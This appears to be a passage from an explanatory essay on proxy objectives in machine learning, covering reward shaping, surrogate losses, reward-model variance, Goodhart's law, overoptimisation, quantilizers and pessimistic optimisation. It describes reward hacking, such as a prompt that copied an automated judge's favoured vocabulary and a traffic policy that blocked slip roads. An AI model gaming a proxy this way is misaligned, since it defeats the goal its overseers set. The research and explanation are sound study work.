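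[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each situation in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The exit has a potential of 0, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), or 3 for any route from square 0. A program that wanders for ever also gets 3, because the discount shrinks the leftover term towards zero. For leaving, the program that walks straight to the exit gets a discounted reward of 0.81, and the one that steps back gets 0.66. The gap is 0.15 with or without the shaping, so the best policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, stays the same.

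A reward like the bicycle's would instead give the program 1 for each step towards the exit and nothing for a step back. Walking straight out would then be worth 2.71 in extra rewards plus 0.81 for leaving, or 3.52. Moving back and forth for ever between the first two squares would be worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or 5.26, so the best policy would be never to leave.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any extra reward without the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) will, in some environment, change which policies are best. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another kind of bonus safely, but one who doesn't can be sure only of this kind. The designer also has to give every ending a potential of 0. If the program could finish in a dead end with a high potential, the last term would not vanish and the dead end might become worth staying in.

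The guarantee covers how policies compare, but not how quickly the program finds a good one. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a common family of learning methods, shaping has the same effect as giving the program Φ as its first guess at how good each situation is. A good guess saves a lot of exploration, but the program has to unlearn a bad one, such as straight-line distance in a maze full of dead ends.

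People still use the idea where rewards are rare. *SLOPE (2026)* applies it to programs that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. The paper plots the rewards that three such programs predicted for situations where the true reward was zero. Two of the plots were flat or nearly flat, but the one for SLOPE's program rose and fell clearly, so that program had something to follow before its first success. Such a slope is useful only if it leads toward the goal, and a plot of predicted rewards can't establish that by itself.

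### Counting errors in a way that has a slope

In other problems, every attempt produces feedback on the goal, but in a form that the learning method cannot use. Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score and calls it spam if the score is above zero, and the goal is to make as few errors as possible. Most such programs learn by gradients, which means they calculate how a tiny change in each internal weight would affect the objective, then change the weights in the direction that improves it. But a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every message on the same side of zero, so the number of errors stays the same and the gradient doesn't show which way to change the weights.

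Designers therefore minimise something smoother, called a *surrogate loss*. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for a genuine message, and let m be y times the filter's score, so that m is positive when the filter is right. A popular surrogate is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). It is 0 for a message with m of 1 or more, 0.9 for one the filter only just gets right (m = 0.1), and 1.1 for one it only just gets wrong (m = −0.1). If a small change in the weights raises m for that last message from −0.1 to −0.05, the filter still gets it wrong, but the loss falls, so the program can detect the improvement.

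*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), by Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe, works out when the filter with the lowest surrogate loss, such as hinge loss, also makes the fewest errors. The condition, called *classification calibration*, is checked for one kind of message at a time. Suppose that 60% of messages with a certain wording are spam. The filter makes the fewest errors on them by giving them a positive score. A surrogate is calibrated if, for every such percentage other than 50%, any score that fails to pick the more common label has a higher average loss than the best score.

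The hinge loss passes. For a score f between −1 and 1, the average loss on these messages is

0.6 × (1 − f) + 0.4 × (1 + f) = 1 − 0.2f

This is lowest at f = 1, so the filter labels them spam. The similar loss max(0, −m) fails. It is 0 whenever the filter is right by any margin, and its average is 0.4f for positive scores and −0.6f for negative ones, so the average is lowest at f = 0, where the filter gives no decision. For convex losses, whose graphs never curve downwards, Bartlett and colleagues reduce the condition to checking that the loss has a definite slope at m = 0 and that this slope is negative. The hinge loss passes because its slope there is −1, while the other loss has a corner there and so no definite slope.

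With a calibrated surrogate, driving the average loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. This guarantee extends to filters that are nearly the best. With the hinge loss, for example, a filter whose average loss is within 0.05 of the minimum has an error rate within 5 percentage points of the minimum. Potential-based shaping does the same for policies. It leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so a policy that is nearly the best under the shaped reward is just as close to the best under the original reward.

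But the proof assumes that the filter can give any score to any kind of message, and a simple filter can't. For example, a filter might look only at exclamation marks and score each message by multiplying their number by a weight w. Suppose it learns from nine spam messages with one exclamation mark each and one genuine message with twenty. Any positive w classifies the nine spam messages correctly, and any negative w only the genuine one. Yet the hinge loss is lowest when w is −0.05, which gets all nine spam messages wrong.

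| w | Loss on the nine spam messages | Loss on the aunt's message | Total loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 8.55 | 2 | 10.55 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 9.45 | 0 | 9.45 | 9 |

The error count treats all errors alike, while the hinge loss also depends on how wrong the filter is. With a positive weight, the filter would be very wrong about the aunt. A more flexible filter that could score one exclamation mark and twenty separately would get all ten messages right with no hinge loss. The surrogate is as well calibrated as before, but the original filter is too limited to benefit.

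### The best reward for a limited learner

One can also start from the limits and choose the substitute to suit them. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg did this for reinforcement learning in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They separate the designer's goal from the reward function that the designer gives the program. To find the best reward function in a set R, let the program learn with each of them in a range of environments, see how well it does by the designer's goal G, and keep the winner:

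r* = argmax over r in R of the expected value of G when the program learns from r

If the program could plan without limit and knew its environment, no reward would work better than the designer's own goal. A real program may do better with a different reward, just as a bounded-optimal program may use a rule of thumb.

Suppose a program runs a farm for two seasons, starting with 100 sacks of seed, and its designer wants it to make as much money as possible. It can sell a sack for £1, or plant it and harvest four sacks the next season. If the program gets 1 point of reward for each pound it earns and plans for both seasons, it plants everything and then sells the harvest for £400. If it plans only for the current season, it sells all 100 sacks at once for £100. But if the designer adds a reward of 2 points for every sack planted in the first season, the short-sighted program also plants everything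 and makes £400.

The reward for planting doesn't help the program that can plan ahead, which would plant the seed anyway. The reward is also easy to get wrong. If the designer forgets to withdraw it in the second season, both programs will plant the whole harvest and make no money.

In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, an animal had to learn to open boxes. The designer's goal was for it to eat as much as possible, but food appeared in the boxes only during the second half of its life. An animal rewarded only for eating had no incentive to practise before then. The best reward function the researchers found also rewarded opening boxes, so the animal was already good at it when the food arrived. If the animal had already known how to open boxes, the extra reward would have distracted it from eating.

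In a related paper of the same year, Sorg, Singh and Lewis simulated a forager that could look only a few steps ahead. It found more food when they added a reward for going to places it hadn't visited recently. This resembles novelty search, but the forager was still rewarded for finding food.

The designer judges every candidate reward by how well it serves the original goal. If that goal is one of the candidates, the winner does at least as well on average as the goal would if used as the reward, provided that the designer tests each candidate enough to rule out luck. This holds only in the environments used for the comparison. For example, an animal that likes opening boxes will do badly where some boxes are traps. The comparison also takes a lot of computation, because testing each reward function requires the program to learn for a whole lifetime.

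### Why accurate marks can teach slowly

Language models learn partly from reward models, which score answers by predicting what people would think of them. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a language model poorly.

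A less accurate reward model can train a language model faster. Suppose a question has three possible answers: A is good, B is mediocre and C is dreadful. The language model gives A about half the time, B about half the time, and C almost never. One reward model scores them 1, 0.98 and −1, which is the right order. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0, which wrongly puts B below C. The language model needs to learn to prefer A to B, and the strength of the training signal towards A is proportional to the difference between their scores. That difference is 0.02 with the accurate reward model and 2 with the inaccurate one, so the inaccurate one gives a signal a hundred times as strong. The accurate one uses most of its range of scores to separate C from the other two, which helps little because the language model almost never gives C.

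Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the language model gives to the same question. They prove that the time it takes to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The variance depends on the language model as well as on the scores. A language model that split its outputs between A and C would learn faster from the first reward model than from the second, so no single reward model is best for training every language model.

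They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Because human judgements are expensive, they used scores from a high-quality reward model as the "true" scores. They trained five other reward models on these scores, varying how many of the examples came from the language model. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat reward model by keeping the true ranking and squeezing the scores together. The table leaves out two of the five trained models.

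| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Reward model trained on other answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

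Training on the squeezed version produced much slower improvement than training on reward models that got over a third of the comparisons wrong. For the first couple of passes through the training questions, training on one of the proxies improved the true score faster than training on the true score itself. After one pass, improvement in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.51 with its accuracy on other answers. The comparison included a reward model built to be both accurate and flat, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

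High variance alone is not enough. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores every time, but it was inaccurate, and the true scores didn't rise accordingly.

The advantage of an inaccurate teacher may also be temporary. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the true scores, and it could start to fall, which is called overoptimisation. The advantage also depends on learning by gradients. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of answers, so it would pick the same answers with the squeezed version as with the true scores, and no reward model could do better than the true scores.

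Later work has applied the same idea to choosing practice questions. *LLM-as-a-Tutor (2026)* explains that if every attempt at a question earns the same reward, the model can't learn which attempt was better. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward variance is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time. *MMR1 (2025)* proves that the expected improvement from a question is at least proportional to its reward variance, which is a bound in the opposite direction to Razin and colleagues' limit. Picking questions this way is a fairly safe kind of indirectness, because it changes what the model practises on but not how its answers are marked.

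### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that a reward model can teach faster because it is wrong about particular answers. In their example, the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all the others −1. Suppose that a language model starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20%, and bad ones the rest. Its average reward is −0.62. Training pushes each answer up or down by how often the model gives it, times how far its reward is above or below the average:

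- best answer: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016
- mediocre answer: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284

Training pushes the model towards the mediocre answer more than 17 times as strongly as towards the best one. Soon the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time and hardly ever produces the best one, so it has little chance to learn that a better answer exists. If the reward model instead wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, and the model moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save any amount of training time, provided the best answer is rare enough at the start.

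The proof assumes that learning one answer doesn't affect the others. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may be a useful step towards learning the best one. The best answer must also still have the highest score. The error then changes how training proceeds but not which answer it ends on, provided that the model gives the best answer at least occasionally. If the model never does, it gives up a decent answer and gains nothing in return.

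Potential-based shaping guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but not that learning is faster. Shang and colleagues point out that an error in the reward can change how policies rank and still speed up learning, while one that preserves the ranking can slow it down. A designer who wants to be sure of preserving the optimal policy may therefore choose a different reward from one who needs a good policy after limited training.

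They tried a practical version with a small language model that had to follow two instructions, such as starting with a verb, in the same answer. One reward function gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, half points could lead the model to learn the easy one and ignore the hard one, while the stricter reward taught it both. When the instructions were about equally easy at the start, either reward usually worked. But in other cases with one easy and one hard instruction, half points taught the model both quickly and the stricter reward failed.

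## When does a substitute goal stop serving the original one?

A flawed reward model can improve a language model quickly at first and later make it worse. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy. His law was that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people know the shorter version, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

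Neither version explains why the measure stops working. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which often occur together, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more precisely.

- *Regressional.* Picking the highest proxy score also tends to pick an error in that option's favour. The candidate with the best result in a job test is usually good, but not as good as the result suggests, because part of it was luck.
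- *Extremal.* The proxy goes along with the goal in the ordinary range, but not at the extreme values that hard selection reaches. Exam scores rise with hours at the desk up to about five hours, so someone who had only seen students study for one to five hours might wrongly recommend ten.
- *Causal.* The proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks raises the class average without teaching anyone anything.
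- *Adversarial.* Someone with other aims learns what the proxy is and exploits it. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them.

Regressional error comes with every inexact proxy, but it need not make pushing harder a mistake. Suppose that a test score is ability plus independent luck, and that both follow bell curves. Then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain,

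expected ability above average = test score above average × V(ability) / (V(ability) + V(luck))

where V is the variance. If ability and luck vary equally, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is, on average, 10 points better than average. The firm should expect some disappointment, but it should still hire the candidate with the highest score. So if the original goal falls while the proxy rises, something other than this kind of luck must be responsible.

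### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can stop serving the original goal because it leaves out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person wants more of several features of the world, but the robot's proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature also has a minimum value.

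They prove that if the robot's efforts settle on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. If an omitted feature were still above its bound, the robot could lower it a little, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy score. It could then raise the score by spending those resources on a feature the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

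Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

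Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each (invented figures), for a total of 18.8, and none of them can fall below 0. As the program raises revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The program keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0, which leaves the total at 14.1, worse than at the start.

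But driving the omitted features to their lower bounds isn't always bad, because gains in the other features may outweigh the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that for any given level of true value, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or leaves true value below that level. They prove that under this condition, the robot will eventually push true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

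### Worse than what?

Neth objects that this does not show that true value will fall, because the features may not be able to sink that low. In his example, someone cares about two things, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither can be negative, and a state is affordable if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Compactness holds here. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising the proxy drives y to 0, which leaves 2^x ≤ 19, so x and the true value both end at about 4.25.

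Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. The optimiser in the table is assumed to raise x without changing y until it runs out of resources, and only then to start sacrificing y.

| Start (x, y) | True value at the start | Highest on the way | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Maximising the proxy leaves someone who starts from (3, 3) worse off than doing nothing. Someone who starts from (2, 2) gains slightly, but would have gained much more by stopping halfway. If y could fall to −10, both would end at about −5.7, the kind of disaster Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have in mind. This doesn't happen in Neth's example because y can't fall below 0.

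Neth also thinks compactness excludes too much, since it rules out any measure of value that limits how bad things can get. For example, one could squeeze x + y into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than which. The proxy would still lead to the same bad corner, but compactness would no longer hold.

He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy puts every omitted feature at its lower bound, so it must then miss the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were.

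Minimal Balance holds from both starting points in the example. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Losing all of y would leave a value of at most 4.25, which is less than the present value of 6 at (3, 3) but more than the present value of 4 at (2, 2).

These conditions are more useful than compactness because they specify what the result is worse than. But assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. To know that it holds, one must know that no gain from pursuing the proxy could make up for losing the omitted feature, and people often use a proxy because such things are hard to judge. The condition still gives a reason to consider how much one has to lose. In Neth's example, a university department uses its number of publications as a proxy and ends up flooding journals with versions of the same paper. A department should worry about this more if its papers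 are important, because it has more to lose.

Both conditions concern the end of the process. Neither says how long the proxy will help before it starts to do harm.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues looked for that point by experiment. To avoid collecting a great many human judgements, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true ones, as Razin and colleagues later did. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then used the smaller models as proxies, either to pick the best of n answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

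The true score typically rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, OpenAI's measure of optimisation pressure. If the true score starts at 0, the curves are approximately

best-of-n sampling: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much the pressure helps at first, and β how quickly that benefit wears off. With best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is much better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted to existing results.

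Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The results might differ with human judges, since the judge in this study was also a reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the KL divergence may be at most K, the largest gain in the true score grows roughly as

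√min(K, log M)

Picking the best of n answers uses a divergence of about log n, so a larger divergence limit K allows a choice among more answers. But M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, so choosing among more than that doesn't help. The achievable gain grows with the square root of log M because the best of many draws from a bell curve improves only slowly with more draws. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

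Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the judge. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score. A formula with log M in place of its square root fits almost equally well, explaining 99.0%, but one proportional to M explained only 57%. Designers can therefore expect to need much more data for each further improvement. The formula is less useful for deciding when to stop, because Aouad and colleagues found the best stopping points by looking at the true scores.

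### Where the errors are

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues identified in 2025 four ways the true score can change when a program chooses among sampled answers. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

Wahi uses a small invented model to show why the shape varies. A program gives one of five answers, and there are two possible proxies for each answer's true value.

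| Answer | How often the program gives it | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, d and e. Proxy B is about right except on answer a, which is both the most common and the worst. Because there are only five answers, we can calculate the exact average result when the program produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

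| n | Score on proxy A | True value using A | Score on proxy B | True value using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, eight tries are usually enough to find c but too few to make e likely. With a hundred tries, d or e turns up about 98% of the time and beats c. With proxy B, every extra try makes a more likely to be among the answers, so even the mildest selection does harm.

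Wahi also tried a method that could shift the program's answers in only one way and only up to a limit, as a rough stand-in for rewriting a prompt. With proxy A, the true value ended at 0.60, because the limit kept the method from settling on e. With proxy B, the true value fell to 0.04. The limit protected against errors that were hard to reach, but not against an error in the program's most common answer.

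The true score can also stay the same while the substitute score rises. In a real case that Wahi reports, a revised prompt copied the vocabulary that an automated judge favoured, which raised the share of a system's explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Pushing less hard

If optimising hard for a proxy does harm, one remedy is to optimise less. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues for this in *Don't over-optimize things*, using the story of Bob, the assistant whose search for the fastest journey ended with his boss, Alice, skydiving onto a hotel roof. Bob could have asked Alice more about what she wanted, and he would have learned that she minded breaking the law, risking her life and spending thousands of dollars. Or he could have searched less, by taking the first fairly good option or by listing several and choosing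 the one that felt best.

If Bob searches less, he keeps relying on the good sense that led him to taxis and trains. But if he stops at the 90-minute taxi, he won't find the 65-minute helicopter, which Alice might have gladly paid for. Cotton-Barratt recommends hard optimisation when the purpose is clear, as in the final of a chess tournament with a large prize. He also recommends it when some options may be hundreds of times better than others, or when someone is only looking for ideas and can still reject the silly ones.

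In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more exact way to limit how strongly a proxy is optimised, called a *quantilizer*. It uses a proxy and a base distribution, which gives the probability that some ordinary source, such as a competent person, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the highest-ranked ones that make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their original probabilities. It imitates the source when q is 1 and gets closer to maximising the proxy as q approaches 0.

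A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as great. In Wahi's model with proxy A, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses among c, d and e. It gives e, the answer that the proxy overrates most, 2.5% of the time instead of 0.5%. The average true value of its answers is 0.79, which is higher than best-of-n sampling achieves with any n. With q = 0.04, it chooses only between d and e, and the average drops to 0.36.

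The guarantee offers little protection if the ordinary source often does harm. With proxy B and q = 0.5, the quantilizer always gives the worthless answer *a*.

Another option is *early stopping*, which means maximising the proxy but stopping before the true score falls. A common alternative is to penalise a language model during training for moving away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like early stopping. The penalty kept the model from moving as far, but at any given distance the true score was no better than without it. They warn that this result may depend on the details of training.

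### Is holding back a way of optimising the goal?

Suppose two assistants each book Alice a taxi without looking for other options. The first stops there because he knows that unusual travel plans tend to have drawbacks he hasn't thought of, and the second because it's nearly lunchtime. Alice gets to her meeting at the same time either way, but only the first assistant stops for the sake of what she wants. If the taxi drivers were on strike, he would look for a more unusual option, while the second would still go to lunch.

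The earlier test of whether a method would change if it stopped serving the goal also applies to how strongly someone optimises a proxy. In Wahi's model, a designer who uses proxy A and checks the true value of some answers will find that n = 8 works best. The program optimises the proxy when it picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of eight, but the designer is optimising the true value, because she chose n = 8 for its effect on that value.

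The proxy is still useful to her even though she can measure the true value, because choosing n takes far fewer measurements than choosing answers. She might check a hundred answers at each of five settings of n, or 500 in total, and then use the proxy to sort millions.

Optimising a proxy only moderately can also be a mistake. If the proxy differed from the goal only by independent luck, as in the job test, stopping early would lose part of the gain. With proxy B, it is best not to optimise at all. So "push a bit less" is no more reliable as a general rule than "push as hard as possible".

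### Knowing when to stop

The proxy score doesn't show when to stop. Between eight tries and a hundred, proxy A's score rises from 0.78 to 0.95 while the true value drops from 0.68 to 0.29, so waiting for the score to level off would mean stopping far too late. Wahi recommends keeping some independent evidence of quality out of the optimisation process, because evidence that repeatedly guides the process becomes part of what it optimises.

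Neth describes "chill optimization", a strategy in which you build the best proxy you can, maximise it until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. You can do this without measuring the goal fully, as long as you know whether its true value is going up or down. Neth admits that this can also be hard to tell. The damage may appear long after its cause, or things may be getting worse for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while the proxy is still helping.

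Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider updating the proxy as the robot works, so that it always counts the features in which a small improvement would currently do the most good for the resources it uses. They prove that this raises true value if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. Neth replies that the person would need to be able to measure every feature and know how much it matters, in which case she would hardly need a proxy.

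Without any assumption about how the robot behaves, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for the worst case, in which the robot might ruin a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. Switching it off prevents any harm from the robot, but also any improvement. To do better, the person needs to know something about where the proxy is wrong. She can optimise it mildly with some confidence if it overrates only rare and strange options, as proxy A does, but she should fix it first if it overrates something common, as proxy B does.

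## How should a proxy objective be evaluated?

One can judge a proxy by how much of the original goal someone achieves by pursuing it. The student's five hours of sleep were worth having because they improved the exam score, even though sleeping looks nothing like studying. The amount achieved depends on who is pursuing the proxy and how hard. It also means little without a comparison, such as what they would have achieved by pursuing the goal directly or by using another proxy.

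Let f(x) be the true value of an option x, and g(x) its value on the proxy. Then

worth of g = average of f(x) over the options that this optimiser picks by g at this pressure

Hours at the desk were a good proxy for the student when she thought of only two schedules, but a poor one when she considered all eleven. Suppose she instead maximises the count on a phone app that counts her hours of sleep up to five, and studies for the rest of the night. She then gets her best score, 0.43, even if she considers every schedule. Hours of sleep resemble knowledge of the course much less than hours of study do, but here they are the better proxy.

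### A hundred options

A proxy can also match the goal almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible choice. Suppose there are a hundred options. Ninety-nine have true values from 1 to 99, and the proxy scores each of them correctly. The last has a true value of 0, but the proxy scores it 100. The correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.94, yet choosing the option with the highest proxy score selects the worthless one.

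Someone who compares only some of the options usually does much better. If she draws k of them at random, the worthless one is missing with probability 1 − k/100, and she then gets the best of the k, which is worth 100k/(k + 1) on average. With ten options, that makes

0.9 × 90.9 = 81.8

| Options compared | Average proxy value of her choice | Average true value of her choice | Average if she could compare by true value |
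|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 81.8 | 90.8 |
| 20 | 96.2 | 76.2 | 95.2 |
| 50 | 99.0 | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

Comparing about ten options by the proxy is far better than picking one blindly, which gives 49.5. Whether it is better than direct pursuit depends on how many true values she can measure. She should use the proxy if she can measure only four, because the best of four averages 79.8, but ignore it if she can measure five, because the best of five averages 83.2.

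She can do better still by ranking all hundred options by the proxy, measuring the true value of the top two and keeping the better one, which gets her 99 every time. The proxy is useless for choosing the final option from the full list, but very good for drawing up a shortlist.

### Why one overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, worked out how much an optimiser can lose by maximising a proxy. Let x* be the option with the highest true value and x̂ the one with the highest proxy value. The loss, called *regret*, is f(x*) − f(x̂). Take any option x, then add and subtract g(x) and g(x̂):

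f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(x̂)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)]

1. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no option has a higher proxy value than x̂. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger, so

   f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − g(x)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)]

2. The last bracket is the amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen option. It cannot be more than the largest overestimate of any option, so

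   f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − g(x)] + sup [g(x) − f(x)]

   where sup means the largest value over all options.

3. This is true for every x in the remaining bracket, so it is true for the one that makes that bracket smallest. Writing inf for the smallest value,

   f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ inf [f(x*) − g(x)] + sup [g(x) − f(x)]

The inf term equals inf ([f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)]), where the first bracket is how far x falls short of the best option and the second is how much the proxy underrates x. This term is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy doesn't underrate. The sup term is small only if the proxy doesn't overrate any option by much.

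In the hundred-option example, the inf term is 99 − 100 = −1 and the sup term is 100 − 0 = 100, so the bound is 99, which equals the actual regret. If the last option instead has a true value of 100 and a proxy value of 0, the correlation is still 0.94 and the average error is the same, but the optimiser picks the option worth 99 and the regret is 1.

The bound can be far too pessimistic. A proxy that gave every option half its true value would still lead to the best choice, but if the true values ran from 0 to 99, the bound would be 49.5. Doubling the proxy would fix this. The bound also assumes that the optimiser compares every option, so it doesn't apply to someone who looks at only ten of them.

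The derivation helps in deciding what to check, because before step 2 the only overestimate that matters is that of the chosen option. Someone who tests the proxy on ten random options will miss the worthless one nine times out of ten and conclude that the proxy is perfect. Testing the option with the highest proxy value will reveal the problem immediately.

### Low error in training

Designers usually train a reward model to have a low average error on a set of examples, but the average can be low even when one overestimate is huge. Suppose a worthless option makes up one in 10,000 of the examples and the model overestimates its value by 100. This adds only 0.01 to the average error. To rule out an overestimate of 5 on that option, the average error would have to be below 0.0005.

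Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough average error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of examples on which a learned reward function can reach that level and still lead to high regret.

Buckman and colleagues expect this to be common when a program learns from a fixed set of past experience. Most tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, and the data usually contain little information about most of them. The program will probably overrate some of those policies, and a policy it picks because it overrated it will probably be bad. Even unlimited data from a nearly optimal policy may not help, because such data would contain little information about other policies.

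Their remedy is to be pessimistic. In a simplified form, the program ranks options by

g(x) − α × u(x)

where u(x) is how far g(x) might be from the truth and α, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose that the ninety-nine ordinary options have an uncertainty of 1 and the last has an uncertainty of 100. With α = 1, the worthless option gets 0 and the best ordinary one gets 98, so the program picks the best. It would also reject an unfamiliar option that really was worth 100. Buckman and colleagues say that the best α generally lies between the two extremes.

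### How far a correlation can be trusted

The correlation between a proxy and a goal depends on the options over which it is measured. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars are supposed to shorten everyone's journey, and the designer uses average speed as the proxy. When the cars drive much as people do, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys. But a program that maximises average speed learns to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the slip roads never finish their journeys.

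Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the correlation r under a *base policy*, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. They say that *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. They also prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ_f ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ_g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

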